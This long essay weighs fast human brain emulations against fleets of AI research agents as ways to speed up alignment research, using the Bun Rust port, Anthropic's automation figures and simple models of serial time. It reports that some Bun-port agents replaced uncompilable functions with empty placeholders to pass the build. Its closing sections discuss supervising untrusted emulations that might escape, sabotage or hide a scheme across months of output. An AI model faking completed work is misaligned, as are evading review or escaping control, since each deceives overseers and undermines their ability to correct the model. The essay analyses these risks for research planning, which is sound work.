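The first full run went wrong within about two minutes, when agents sharing one copy of the code began to undo each other's changes. Later, when a function would not compile, some agents replaced it with an empty placeholder instead of fixing it, until Sumner changed the instructions. The rented machine's disk was also too slow, so a single search could freeze all the agents for minutes.

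The AI agents that rewrote Bun in Rust produced about 1,300 lines a minute at their fastest, but none of that code worked yet. The finished change added about a million lines, which would have taken 13 hours at that pace, but the whole job took 264 hours, about 20 times as long. According to The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun's rapid Rust rewrite with AI?*, the translation took about two days and fixing compiler errors took about 12 hours. Most of the remaining time was spent getting the program to run and pass its tests on six kinds of machine.

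The agents wrote 690 million tokens. If all 64 worked throughout, each averaged about 11 tokens a second, including waits. They read more than a hundred tokens for each one they wrote. Reading is faster than writing because the model already has all the tokens and can process them in parallel. A single agent writing 100 tokens a second without pause would have taken 80 days to produce the same output, so the project's speed came more from parallel work than from fast writing.

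Sumner estimates that three engineers who knew the code would have needed about a year for the port, about 30 times as long as the agents took. The gain per agent is much smaller. The 64 agents worked for 704 agent-days, compared with 1,095 engineer-days counting nights and weekends, so each agent did about 1.6 times as much per calendar day as an engineer would have. But the agents ran for almost 17,000 hours in total, while three engineers work only about 6,000 hours in a year, so an agent did about a third as much per working hour as an engineer would have.

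The result seems sound. It passed the whole test suite, with no tests removed, and Sumner reports 19 new bugs, all since fixed. Willison (2026) reports finding the names of 563 Rust source files inside Anthropic's Claude Code program, which confirms that the company ships the new version.

Porting is unusually well suited to agents, though. The old program defined exactly what the new one should do, over a million automatic checks tested whether it did, and the work split into 1,448 files. Alignment research usually has no finished answer to copy, and often no test to distinguish a right answer from a plausible one. It would be surprising if 64 agents sped up alignment research as much. The estimate of three engineer-years is also Sumner's own, and nobody had human engineers do the same port for comparison.

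### Thirty thousand agents

In September 2026, Anthropic published figures on how much of its own AI research its models do. Raj reports in *AI is now building AI* that in August about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering at any given time on the company's most-used internal platform. Anthropic also analysed more than a billion of the agents' decisions from that month. If those were all the decisions they made, each agent made one about every 80 seconds on average.

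Anthropic rates its work on a scale developed by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress. The scale runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where AI works with no human involved. At AL3, AI does large pieces of a task under close direction. At AL4, it completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises, and Anthropic describes this as work that Claude "leads". In August, Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February, and more than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, though none had reached AL5.

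About 12% of the computing power used for AI-driven research and development went to safety work in a sample week in July. If the agents were divided in the same proportion, about 3,600 of them worked on safety.

Anthropic chose what to measure and measured it itself. It based the index on internal records such as Slack messages, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, and outsiders can't repeat the exercise. More generally, *When AI Builds AI*, from the Georgetown University research centre CSET, found that evidence on the automation of AI research depends almost entirely on patchy information that companies choose to release.

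METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, has since carried out one outside check, spending 11 weeks examining Anthropic's data and interviewing its staff. It estimates that in October 2026 the company was improving its models about twice as fast as it did from March 2024 to October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR attributes about 80% of this acceleration to the use of AI, also with a lot of uncertainty, and is confident that faster growth in computing power did not cause it.

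The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports a far higher figure from informal staff polls, in which users of the most capable internal model said on average that it made them about 12 times as productive. METR treated the polls as very weak evidence because people put little effort into their answers and because speeding up individual employees does not speed up the whole company to the same degree. Both figures could be right. If AI sped up 55% of the company's work twelvefold and the other 45% took as long as before, the company's work as a whole would go about twice as fast.

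Readers also have to take METR's result partly on trust. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the removal because the details would help other developers speed up, in a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). By his account, METR concluded that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to training a model on its own.

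By the formula for researcher-years, 30,000 agents writing at three times the speed of speech would supply about 90,000 researcher-years a year. A company with 90,000 extra human researchers might still progress only twice as fast if they all had to wait for the same training runs. The agents also can't yet do everything a researcher does, so multiplying their number by their writing speed is a poor measure of how much research they complete.

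### Agents on an emulation's chips

The sceptical 2026 memo on emulation allots 20,000 H100s to one emulation and calculates that the same hardware could run 1,250 to 2,500 copies of a frontier model at once, at 8 to 16 H100s per copy.

Each of the fleet's 1,250 to 2,500 copies of the weights can serve a batch of requests. With 100 short conversations per copy, the fleet would handle 125,000 to 250,000 at once. Research agents need far more memory, because each keeps a long record of what it has read and done. If an agent's cache takes 24 gigabytes instead of 2.4, the eight chips in the example have room for ten agents, and the fleet could run 12,500 to 25,000.

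The Bun port allows a rough check on this. Its tokens would have cost about $165,000 at Anthropic's public rates, or about $10 per agent per hour. The 20,000 chips rent for $40,000 an hour, which would pay for about 4,100 such agents. The chips could probably run more, because the public price presumably includes a profit margin. However, the $10 figure assumes that 64 agents were working on average. If there were fewer, each cost more per hour, and the same money would pay for fewer agents.

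Prices suggest that the memo's figure is too low for agents by a factor of about two, and the memory calculation suggests a factor of about ten. This strengthens the memo's argument that emulations can't compete on cost. The memo also predicts that models of 2028 to 2030 may need 100 or more chips each, which would cut the count to about 200 instances. But each instance could run many agents, because 100 chips have 8 terabytes of memory. If the weights took 5 terabytes, the other 3 would hold 125 agents' caches of the same size as before, and the fleet would still run 25,000 agents. The real number would be lower, since larger models tend to need larger caches.

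Running more agents in parallel doesn't let any one of them sustain a longer line of thought, and the same is true of emulations. Each agent writes faster than people speak, but that doesn't show how long it can work on one problem without losing track. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* cites METR's result for Claude Mythos Preview, a model from earlier in 2026, which could handle tasks that would take a skilled person at least 16 hours, succeeding about half the time at that length. METR could not measure much further with the tasks it had. An emulation that kept the ability to learn could in principle work on a problem for years, as the person it was copied from could.

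The table compares the two on 20,000 H100s at $2 per chip-hour. It does not account for the quality of the agents' alignment work, and its figures for finished work are based on Sumner's estimate for a port.

| | One emulation | Agents running on a language model |
|---|---|---|
| Copies at once | 1 | About 4,100 at public prices; 12,500 to 25,000 by the memory calculation |
| Speed of each copy | About 1×, or 5× on the memo's optimistic figure | About 3× speech in the Bun port; up to 11× by the memory calculation |
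| Cost of one copy per wall-clock hour | $40,000 | About $10 at public prices; $1.60 to $3.20 by the memory calculation |
| Cost of an hour of human work | $8,000 to $40,000 per subjective hour | About $28 per engineer's working hour replaced |
| Work done in 11 days for $10.6 million | 11 to 55 subjective days | About 64 ports the size of Bun's, or 190 engineer-years |

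## How much alignment research extra thinking time buys

An emulation running at 5× speed lives through five years in each calendar year, but it completes five years of research only if that research is all thinking. Researchers also wait for models to train and for other people to answer, and thinking faster doesn't shorten those waits.

### Thinking and waiting

Let f be the share of a project's duration that researchers at ordinary speed spend thinking. If the thinking runs s times faster and everything else takes as long as before, the project as a whole speeds up by a factor of

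speedup = 1 ÷ ((1 − f) + f ÷ s)

This is Amdahl's law again, with thinking as the part of the job that can go faster.

| Share of thinking (f) | s = 5 | s = 30 | s = 1,000 | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.7 | 1.9 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 3.6 | 7.7 | 9.9 | 10 |
| 0.99 | 4.8 | 23 | 91 | 100 |

A two-year project that is half thinking and half waiting takes just over 14 months at 5× speed and 12 months at 1,000×, so most of the benefit comes from the first few multiples of speed. Very high speeds save much more time only when a project involves almost no waiting, and even then waiting soon takes up most of the remaining time. In a ten-year project that is 99% thinking, an emulation at 1,000× finishes the thinking in under four days, but the other 1% still takes five weeks. Those five weeks would feel like a hundred years to the emulation if it were left running, so its operators would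 presumably pause it.

The value of f depends on the kind of research. Proving a theorem about AI systems or finding a good definition of deception takes little besides time to think, but finding out whether a certain training method makes models deceptive requires training some models. Suppose an experiment takes a week to design, three weeks of training and a week to analyse. Then f is 0.4, and an emulation running at 5× finishes in 3.4 weeks instead of five, while even the fastest emulation would still need the three weeks of training.

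Anthropic's figures in the previous section, a twelvefold gain for individual staff and a twofold gain for the company, fit an f of about 0.55. If alignment research had the same mix, infinitely fast thinkers would speed it up only 2.2 times. This estimate is rough at best, because the twelvefold figure comes from an informal poll and most of the company's research is not about alignment.

### More experiments at once

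The formula assumes that fast researchers carry out the same project as slow ones, but they would probably plan it differently. They could think longer before each experiment and learn more from the results, or run more experiments at the same time.

Suppose researchers want to find how much of some kind of training data makes a model start to deceive its users. They have 1,024 possible amounts to distinguish, and each test takes a week-long training run. If they run one test at a time and halve the range after each result, they need ten runs and ten weeks. If they test 31 evenly spaced amounts at a time, they narrow the range to 32 amounts in the first week and to one in the second, using 62 runs in total. If they run 1,023 tests at once, they have the answer in one week.

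So a project can shorten the waits by using much more computing, but it needs the same chips to run the emulations. The example is also unusually straightforward, since the researchers know from the start what they are looking for. In more open-ended research, each result changes which questions are worth asking next, so researchers can't plan the second round of experiments until they have seen the results of the first.

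### The slow corporation

A 2025 thought experiment, the slow corporation, starts instead with what researchers would lose if someone took away their time or computing power.

In one thought experiment, a laboratory has 10,000 chips and a year to use them. The slow corporation has the same staff and the same total amount of computing, but it has to do everything in one week, on 520,000 chips. It would probably achieve very little, because its staff could start a huge number of experiments at once but would have hardly any time to think about the results and decide what to try next. The argument is that if losing time to think does that much damage, a laboratory whose staff think 52 times faster should get far more out of its chips than an ordinary one.

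The inference is weaker than it looks. If a laboratory spends half its time thinking and half waiting for experiments, and extra chips make the experiments proportionally faster, then by the bottleneck formula the slow corporation would finish about two weeks' worth of ordinary work in its week. That is a 27th of what the ordinary laboratory does in a year with the same computing. The fast laboratory would finish about two years' worth in a year. Both results come from the same value of f, so it is consistent to believe that cutting thinking time would drastically reduce output and that adding more would barely double it. Any organisation that has balanced its staff and equipment will suffer badly if it loses most of either.

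A defender of the thought experiment would answer that the formula holds research methods fixed. People with 52 years to think about one year's computing might find experiments that need less computing, or a theory that makes some experiments unnecessary. Salamon hoped for something similar when she suggested that fast emulations would replace brute force with understanding.

If the laboratory had a full year but only about 190 chips, it could still work out how a small model computes its answers, but it could not study a failure that appears only in the most capable models. The loss from cutting computing therefore varies a great deal between alignment problems, as does how much of it thinking alone can make up for.

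### Research that has to happen in order

Some alignment researchers think the field's scarcest resource is serial time. One of them illustrates this with a toy model in which aligning an AGI takes 1,000 researcher-years. Of these, 900 divide into five-year pieces that different people can work on at the same time. The other 100 form four chains of 25 years each, which extra people cannot shorten. If AGI is 26 years away, the work can just be finished in time. If something brings AGI forward by two years, the work cannot be finished in time, even if the same thing also completes all 900 years of parallel work.

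If the model is right, it would be economical to use emulations only for the chains and have living people do the parallel part. In a five-year window, 180 people could do the parallel part for about $360 million in salaries, at the earlier rate of $400,000 a year each. The chains would need only four emulations, one for each, running at 5×. Their 100 researcher-years would cost between $7 billion and $12 billion at the rates worked out earlier. Emulating the other 180 researchers as well would add nine times that amount and would not produce the result any sooner.

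It is hard to tell which work belongs in the chains. Observing how existing models behave seems easy to divide, because thousands of people can each study a different behaviour. Work that depends on having the right concepts seems harder to divide. Einstein needed about eight years to get from special to general relativity, and it is hard to see how eight Einsteins could have done it in one. In the worst case, a field has to train a generation of researchers on a partly correct theory before anyone understands it well enough to see what is wrong with it. If alignment needs three such rounds, the toy model's 25 years is optimistic.

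The same researcher adds that skilled people in this field don't "stack", meaning that four times as many of them would not finish in a quarter of the time. Each strong newcomer tends to start a new line of research instead of pushing an existing one further. Copies of one person might stack better because they agree from the start on what is worth doing, but if the original was wrong about that, every copy would be too.

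Critics reply that a field can gain from scattered efforts even if they don't build on one another. If a few ideas are worth far more than all the others, progress depends on the best idea anyone has, which improves with more attempts. One critic simulated this with a heavy-tailed distribution, in which extreme values are fairly common, and found that the best result grew roughly in proportion to the number of attempts. But this requires the attempts to differ, and copies of the same person would tend to make the same one. The critic also accepts that each attempt may need a minimum amount of time before it produces anything useful.

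A simple model combines luck with that minimum. Suppose each researcher needs five years of preparation and then has a 1% chance per year of finding the key idea. With N independent researchers at speed s, the average wait is about

(5 + 100 ÷ N) ÷ s years

A hundred researchers working at ordinary speed take six years on average, a thousand take 5.1 years, and a hundred working at 5× speed take 1.2 years. Once there are enough researchers, adding more barely reduces the time, while higher speed shortens both the preparation and the search.

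The minimum is hard to estimate from history. For decades, neural network builders used S-shaped functions to set how strongly each artificial neuron responds, before widely adopting the ReLU, a simpler function that replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves the rest unchanged. Perhaps the field had to learn other things first, or perhaps few people had seriously tried the ReLU. Extra people would have helped only in the second case.

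Research done shortly before AGI arrives may also be more useful than earlier research, because researchers will have more money, many more colleagues and something close to the dangerous system to study. A century of thought about systems that nobody has built yet might go into the wrong problems. Those who stress serial time answer that even a large, talented group arriving in the last five years can't rebuild the basic concepts three times before AGI arrives. Fast emulations could in principle offer both advantages by doing decades of thinking in the years when the systems exist, though experiments would still take as long as ever.

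### The dispute over a hundred years

Readers of *Does davidad’s uploading moonshot work?* argued about what a very large amount of serial time would achieve. One doubted that faster alignment researchers would be enough, but expected that people could also upgrade an uploaded mind and that this would work. Another thought that a community of researchers without upgrades could probably solve alignment in a hundred years, if a solution exists. Someone guessed in reply that such a community would settle on a plausible-sounding non-solution and that everyone would die at the end of the hundred years.

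Others asked whether this guess applied only to the researchers working in the field today, or also to the most careful tenth of them, or to a group made up entirely of copies of Eliezer Yudkowsky. Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and has warned about AI for two decades, was an obvious test case for people who share his views. Another reader asked whether the guess assumed that somebody would build AGI when the hundred years ran out, with whichever solution looked best by then. If the researchers could say that they had failed and needed more time, a wrong answer would be less likely to kill anyone.

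Yudkowsky is similarly pessimistic. A comment on the *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update* quotes him as no longer believing that the present civilisation would reach alignment with 30 to 50 years of hard work. He thinks people would have to become more intelligent first, because today's institutions can't tell real alignment work from bogus work. He still thinks the problem is solvable. In *AGI Ruin* he imagines a textbook from a hundred years in the future, containing the simple ideas that turned out to work, and thinks that people who had it could probably build an aligned AI. He expects that people would fail to find or recognise those ideas in time.

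Wei Dai, another long-standing writer on AI risk, objected in the same discussion that nobody can be so certain about the difficulty this far ahead, though he still put the chance of doom from a failure of alignment at about one half. Nate Soares, Yudkowsky's colleague at MIRI, has called alignment a normal problem of mastering a scientific field, perhaps a little harder or easier than others. He is discouraged because hardly anyone works on the hard parts. This is less of a concern for an emulation project, which can choose whom to scan and what they work on.

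One commenter there was much more hopeful, thinking that people without enhancements might solve the technical problem within ten years. By this commenter's count, only about 10 to 20 people had ever tried an original approach, and many of them shared the same basic assumptions. A field can look hopeless until someone drops a wrong assumption that its researchers share. Physicists in the late 1800s, for example, spent decades looking for the ether, the medium they believed light travelled through. Hendrik Lorentz and Henri Poincaré had many of the ideas behind special relativity but never gave up the old picture of space and time, even after Einstein published his theory.

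The ether story supports more research, but not obviously longer research by the same minds. Another century might not have changed Lorentz's view. The commenter wanted more people who start from different assumptions, whereas fast copies of a few trusted researchers would start from only a few sets of assumptions. An emulation project could scan people who disagree with each other, though each scan would be expensive. It could also restart a researcher from her original scan every few decades and give the fresh copy only the written results, so that at least one reader had not spent her life defending them.

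### False solutions

The pessimists' case depends on how well researchers can check their own answers. *Fake alignment solutions* describes a hypothetical proposal that is complicated but elegant. Yudkowsky, Hanson and other experts study it for a very long time and find no flaw. When they test it on a weak AI, the AI stops deceiving its supervisors and behaves well. The proposal might still be false, and the post raises the possibility of dozens of such false solutions for every true one.

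Suppose there are 24 false solutions for each true one, and researchers come across them in random order, accept the first that passes their checks, and never reject a true one.

| Share of false solutions that the checks catch | Chance that the accepted solution is true |
|---|---|
| None | 4% |
| 90% | 29% |
| 99% | 81% |
| 99.9% | 98% |

Speed alone doesn't move a project down this table. If the researchers use their extra time to produce more candidates and check each one as well as before, their chance of accepting a true one stays the same, and they just accept it sooner. The chance improves only if the time makes them better at checking. Ten independent checks that each catch half of the remaining false solutions would together catch 99.9%. But if one mind or ten copies of it make all ten checks, the later ones will tend to miss what the first one missed.

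A reply to *Fake alignment solutions* gives a reason for hope. The writer concedes that a superintelligence could deliberately devise a plan that would fool them, but argues that people looking for honest solutions are not trying to fool anyone. As theory improves, these people become less likely to run into a convincing false solution early in the search. If that is right, a hundred years of theoretical work would help researchers catch a larger share of false solutions as well as produce more candidates, and pessimists would have to explain why understanding would stall.

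An alignment solution only helps if the people who build AI use it, and more thinking time does not make them more likely to do so. One sceptic of uploading, commenting on Dalrymple's plan, thought it at least as plausible that faster researchers would find nothing useful, or would find something useful that everyone then ignored. The sceptic pointed out that not building strong AGI at all would certainly work, but the world has not adopted that strategy.

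### Researchers who can't form memories

Even a hundred years of thinking time would be of little use to an emulation that couldn't remember its work from one day to the next. Dalrymple expects early uploads to have this problem and, according to the host of the dialogue, has compared them to patient H.M., who could no longer form new memories after brain surgery in 1953. H.M. could still hold a conversation and reason about what was in front of him. He could also learn some physical skills through practice, which a frozen emulation could not do.

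Dalrymple's case for scanning only membranes and synapses rests on how fast people react. A commenter objected that the thinking that matters here takes more than five minutes, not three seconds, and may depend on slower changes. Another reader gave the example of the worm *C. elegans*, which learns to prefer a certain temperature partly by adjusting the signalling inside a neuron. This takes several hours and requires new proteins, so a scan of only membranes and synapses could miss that kind of learning.

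Steven Byrnes, a researcher who studies how the brain's learning algorithms bear on AI safety, argued that frozen uploads, which cannot make lasting changes to their synapses, would not be worth much. People can do a lot without such changes. Someone who has never thought about an upside-down purple tree can picture one and answer questions about it at once by combining things she already knows. Byrnes thought GPT-4, which already existed, could do this kind of thing about as well as a person. But people could also work something out over hours, days and weeks, building each new piece of knowledge on the last, and GPT-4 could not. He gave the example of a frozen copy of the physicist Edward Witten, which would know far more string theory than GPT-4 but could not write groundbreaking new papers as Witten can.

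The host proposed a test in which someone who is about to win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad is uploaded, without any plasticity, at the door of the examination room. He guessed that the upload would do about as well as she would, because a past gold medallist had described the answers as just appearing when he concentrated hard. Byrnes had no firm view on the result, but thought the most important learning happened during the months of practice before the exam. Even if the upload won the medal, that would show only that a mind without plasticity can use what it learned before the scan.

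The exam may be too long for a frozen emulation anyway. Contestants get four and a half hours a day for three problems, but according to the sceptical memo, the emulation would probably stay plausible for only seconds or minutes. Researchers would also face problems that no one had trained for, and Byrnes expects such an upload to fail at those. Dalrymple reported that Yudkowsky, too, considers an upload without memory useless for reducing the risk from AI.

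### Splitting problems into short pieces

Dalrymple allowed that a frozen mind might still be enough if Factored Cognition is true, though he was very unsure that it is. Factored Cognition is the hypothesis that people can solve hard problems by breaking them into small pieces, each of which someone can work on without knowing much about the rest.

Suppose a frozen emulation stays coherent for ten minutes. One run reads a question and splits it into ten smaller ones, a fresh run splits each of those into ten more, and so on until the fifth level, where each run answers its question. At every higher level, another run combines ten answers into one. The whole tree takes 12,222 runs, or 2,037 hours of thought, which is about a working year. But only nine runs have to happen in sequence, so with enough copies the tree would take 90 minutes at ordinary human speed.

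If research did divide up like this, into short chains with many branches rather than 25-year chains, high speed would hardly matter. Fifty copies at 1×, about as many as a million H100s could hold by the memo's figures, would finish the tree in under two days for roughly $80 million.

Each run leaves little time to learn anything new. At 250 words a minute, an emulation that did nothing but read could take in 2,500 words before it had to start again, which is plenty for checking one step of a proof but far too little for learning a new branch of mathematics. If the problem calls for a concept that the researcher didn't have when she was scanned, every run that uses the concept has to learn it from scratch. People who stress serial time expect alignment to depend on such concepts.

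Errors also add up. If the final answer is right only when every run is right, and each run goes wrong once in 10,000 times, the whole tree succeeds 29% of the time. For a 90% chance of success, each run could go wrong only about once in 116,000 times. Real problems tolerate more errors than this worst case, and extra runs could check the others. But a run that checks an argument from a 2,500-word summary can't check what the summary left out.

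### Evidence from machine researchers

AI research agents already work somewhat like frozen emulations. A language model's weights normally stay fixed while it works, so an agent relies on whatever text it has in front of it. It can take in hundreds of pages at once, whereas a person has to keep the argument in her head. Such agents can do long pieces of work without lasting learning, which counts against the strongest version of Byrnes's argument. But their success doesn't support the case for frozen emulations, which would also be unable to learn lastingly and would lack the agents' enormous short-term memory.

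The port of Bun was a large job that was easy to divide among agents, but it also produced small false solutions. Some agents wrote empty placeholders that compiled but did nothing. Sumner could correct this within days because placeholders are easy to recognise and the tests covered what the program was supposed to do. An alignment researcher given a plausible theory has no such tests to check it with.

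There is much less evidence on long lines of thought. A 25-year chain of research, at 2,000 working hours a year, is about 3,000 times as long as the 16-hour tasks near the limit of what METR could measure.

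## When emulations at modest speed would still be worth running

An emulation running at 5× or slower could still finish a long research programme given enough calendar time, and it could help with work that needs a particular person's judgement more than speed. Both uses depend on when the first emulation arrives and how far people could trust it.

### Arrival dates

In his essay for Asimov Press, Schons expects a human brain to run on a computer within the next few decades. If researchers first succeed with a brain of under a million neurons, he guesses that a convincing mouse emulation would follow in the 2030s, for about a billion dollars, and a human one by the late 2040s, for tens of billions. He calls these figures optimistic. The costs could easily be ten times higher, and the human emulation could take another 20 to 50 years, possibly until the end of the century.

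Even the optimistic figure requires a huge fall in costs, because tens of billions of dollars for 86 billion neurons allows at most a dollar per neuron. Schons's guide puts the price of a complete wiring diagram at about $100 per neuron for very small brains and over $1,000 for mice. Estimates have fallen steeply before. In 2023, the Wellcome Trust expected a map of the mouse brain to take up to 17 years and human proofreading alone to cost $7 billion to $21 billion. Schons now thinks that better microscopy, protein labels that give each neuron its own colour, and automatic tracing could produce that map, which nobody has yet made, in about five years for $100 million.

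Techniques for recording living brains may improve more slowly. Modellers need recordings to check their work, and Schons thinks robust neuron-by-neuron recording of a whole mouse brain may not be possible until late this century, if ever.

The sceptical 2026 memo broadly accepts Schons's dates but takes them to refer to a frozen, generic brain. That may be too harsh, since Schons says a viable emulation must have plasticity. But he also thinks it unclear how much accuracy is needed to preserve a person's identity, so an emulation of a trusted researcher could arrive well after the first human emulation. The memo expects AGI within 20 years, and probably within five to ten.

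If AGI does come first, it could speed up the remaining work, but cells would grow no faster. The memo's estimate for the steps that would follow is:

| Step | Time | What takes the time |
|---|---|---|
| Working out how neurons change as they learn | 3 to 12 months | Two to four batches of cultured neurons, which each need one to three months to mature |
| Testing the method on a mouse | 2 to 4 months | Scanning a mouse, emulating it and comparing its behaviour, probably more than once |
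| Scanning the human brain | 2 to 4 months | Preparing and imaging the tissue, possibly with several rounds of staining |

Each step mostly has to wait for the one before, so together they take 7 to 20 months. The author thinks six months might be possible if simulations replaced most of the experiments, everything worked the first time and the project spent about $10 billion on equipment. More than a year seems more likely. Scanning destroys the brain, so a team that discovers it failed to record an important molecule cannot scan the same brain again. A careful team might therefore want to emulate a monkey first, which would add time.

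The longer emulations take to build, the faster they must run to finish by a given deadline. Suppose people need the results three years after AGI arrives, and the research takes ten years of serial thought. If the build takes the first 12 months, two years remain, so the emulations must run at 5× human speed. An 18-month build requires nearly 7×, a 24-month build 10× and a 30-month build 20×. Each further six months of delay raises the required speed by more than the last. If emulations can't run faster than 5×, those that arrive less than two years before the deadline can't finish the research in time.

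### A halt in AI development

A moratorium on AI development would move the deadline. The memo uses its model of a moratorium that may collapse in any month to ask how much it would help to prepare in advance. Let h be the chance that the moratorium collapses in any given month, T the months it takes to build emulations, and Δ the number of months that earlier investment saves. The saving matters only if the moratorium collapses in the interval between the earlier and the later arrival date. The chance of that is approximately

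h × Δ × e^(−hT)

The time saved matters little if the moratorium is stable enough that emulations would arrive in time anyway, or so unstable that it would collapse before they arrived even with the saving. The benefit peaks at Δ ÷ (e × T), when the rate of collapse, h, is 1 ÷ T. With a build time T of 12 months and a saving Δ of 0.3 months, that peak is 0.9%. The author settles on 0.3%, since the real rate of collapse is unlikely to be the one that makes preparation most valuable.

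This result depends most on the saving of 0.3 months. If AGI is ten years away, the author assumes that the whole field will spend $600 million by then and shorten the later build by two months. An extra $100 million would be about 15% of the total, so it is credited with 15% of the two months, or 0.3 months. The two-month figure is a judgement, based on the view that AGI could redo most of the earlier work and do it better. If the earlier work instead cut the build from 12 months to six, the chance of emulations arriving in time would rise from 37% to 61% in the same model.

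To judge whether the investment is worthwhile, the author also assumes a 10% chance that emulations are useful in principle, a 10% chance that a moratorium is then politically possible, and a ten-percentage-point drop in existential risk if emulations arrive before the moratorium collapses. Under these assumptions, spending $100 million lowers the risk by about three in a million. Raising both chances to 50% would make the reduction 25 times larger.

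The model stops when the emulations are ready, before they have done any research. The next table extends the model to cover a research programme that needs ten years of serial thought. It assumes that emulations take a year to build and then start the research from the beginning, while living researchers start at once. Each entry gives the chance of finishing the programme before the moratorium collapses.

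| Average life of the moratorium | Living researchers | Emulations at 5× | Emulations at 30× |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | Under 0.01% | 5% | 26% |
| 3 years | 4% | 37% | 64% |
| 10 years | 37% | 74% | 88% |
| 30 years | 72% | 90% | 96% |

Modest speed helps most in the middle rows of the table. If the moratorium lasts ten years on average, running emulations at 5× doubles the chance of success, and increasing the speed to 30× adds much less. Emulations that take B years to build start B years behind living people, so at 1× they never catch up. They finish R years of serial research first if their speed is greater than R ÷ (R − B). With a one-year build, their speed must exceed about 1.1× for a ten-year programme and 2× for a two-year one.

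Governments and companies may find it easier to agree on a slowdown than a halt. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, asked for an extra year or two. At 5×, that would give an emulation five to ten years of serial time, if emulations already existed. If a one-year build began when the slowdown did, a one-year slowdown would leave no time for research, and a two-year slowdown would leave five subjective years. At 1×, the most reasonable guess for the speed of a first emulation on general-purpose chips, the two-year slowdown would leave only one year for research.

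A halt could also free up hardware. The memo uses a forecast of 100 million H100-equivalents worldwide by the end of 2027, and 1% of them would run about 50 emulations. If governments banned the training of larger models, emulation projects might get 10%, enough for 500, though companies would still want chips to run their existing models.

A moratorium on AI would have to cover emulations too, because otherwise they could end the pause they were supposed to make use of. Bradley and Saad imagine governments banning AI beyond a certain level after a series of disasters in the 2030s. By 2080 in their scenario, a company called OpenMind is building emulations, which the ban permits because they don't exceed its benchmarks, and researchers see emulation as the most promising route to AGI.

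### Reasons to trust a known person

Colleagues may have seen how a researcher behaves over decades, including under pressure and when she had something to gain by cheating, while a new AI system has no such record. A participant in *Does davidad’s uploading moonshot work?* argued that human minds usually go wrong in familiar ways, which makes the failures easier to recognise.

The dialogue also argues that a network trained to imitate a person can go wrong on unfamiliar problems, even if it learns from her neural activity instead of her words. But if the makers of an emulation have measured the brain's structure and know the physics of its parts, they can work out what it will do in a new situation by running the process that would have produced the original person's response.

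That guarantee depends on how good the measurements are. If the makers don't know how a certain kind of synapse changes and train a network to fill the gap, the emulation has the imitator's weakness there, and its character may drift.

The memo's author expects errors like this and thinks an upload might be effectively drunk or insane. They also doubt that the original people are reliable enough, or that even a perfect copy would stay reliable in such strange conditions. An uploaded researcher would wake without her body, knowing that the scan had killed her, perhaps among copies of herself, while her friends seemed to speak in slow motion. Nobody has a track record of behaving reliably in that situation. The author adds that developers can see much more of what happens inside a language model and will have put far more work into aligning and testing it. But if that work succeeds, nobody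 needs emulated alignment researchers, so this proposal should be judged against AI systems whose alignment remains in doubt.

Finding suitable volunteers could be another problem. A sceptic commenting on the dialogue thought that people willing to die for an uncertain and probably degraded copy would be unusual and possibly dangerous fanatics. Others replied that astronauts, mountaineers and soldiers accept serious risks for good reasons, and that someone with a few weeks to live would lose little. The sceptic answered that a project could choose only from volunteers able to do the research, and there may be very few brilliant, trustworthy people who are also dying.

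Power could also change someone who had been trustworthy. In the discussion of *A world of competing human emulations is a world I would actually want to live in*, a commenter argued that large differences in power have led to abuse throughout history and that uploading would allow larger differences than ever. The reply was that people would put an enormous amount of work into a plan once uploading looked practical. That is more plausible if emulation arrives slowly than if a project rushes to finish it within a year of AGI.

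### Untrustworthy emulations as assistants

Emulations may become useful before they faithfully reproduce human brains. Shulman (2012), in *Could we use untrustworthy human brain emulations to make trustworthy ones?*, imagines early emulations that resemble amnesiacs with brain damage and that developers have gradually altered to make them more productive. A company or state that waited for better emulations could fall far behind its rivals, and a longer wait would make it more likely that someone deploys untrustworthy ones.

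Shulman therefore asks whether the flawed emulations could shorten the wait by helping to develop good ones. Trustworthy emulations on hardware a hundred times better could do a development team's work about a hundred times faster, apart from delays such as waiting for other programs to run. People would need to supervise untrusted emulations in case they tried to escape or sabotage the project. This would reduce the speedup, but Shulman argues that it could still be large.

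This is a more promising job for a flawed emulation than alignment theory is. If she proposes a better model of a synapse, her supervisors can test it on living tissue or on an emulated mouse, but they have no comparable test for a theory of how to align a superintelligence. The plan still needs emulations that can learn and time for two generations of them.

### Supervising a faster mind

The faster an emulation runs, the more it does unsupervised. At 1,000×, a supervisor's eight-hour working day lasts about 333 subjective days for the emulation. The time from Friday evening to Monday morning lasts more than seven years, during which it could change its mind about the whole project.

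The operators could pause her whenever the supervisors go home, but at 5× with one eight-hour shift a day, this would cut her average speed to about 1.7×. Supervisors working in shifts would avoid that loss but would still need time to read her work. Suppose someone has to approve each eight hours of her work before she continues, and each review takes half an hour. The last column of the table gives her speed compared with a person who needs no reviews.

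| Speed factor | Subjective length of a supervisor's eight-hour day | Subjective length of a 64-hour weekend | Speed with reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5× | 1.7 days | 13 days | 3.8× |
| 30× | 10 days | 80 days | 10× |
| 100× | 33 days | 267 days | 14× |
| 1,000× | 333 days | 7.3 years | 16× |

An emulation at 5× loses about a quarter of its speed to the reviews, while one at 1,000× loses more than 98%. A project that intends to check everything therefore has little use for very high speeds.

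Extra staff can share some of the reading. An emulation that talks without pause at 5× produces 750 words a minute, enough to occupy three people who each read 250 words a minute. At 1,000×, her output would occupy 600 readers, and none of them might recognize a scheme spread thinly over months of her work. Other emulations at the same speed could supervise her without slowing her down, but the project would need to trust them first. Copies of her would be poor supervisors because they might share her reasons for cheating.

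### Upgrading instead of acceleration

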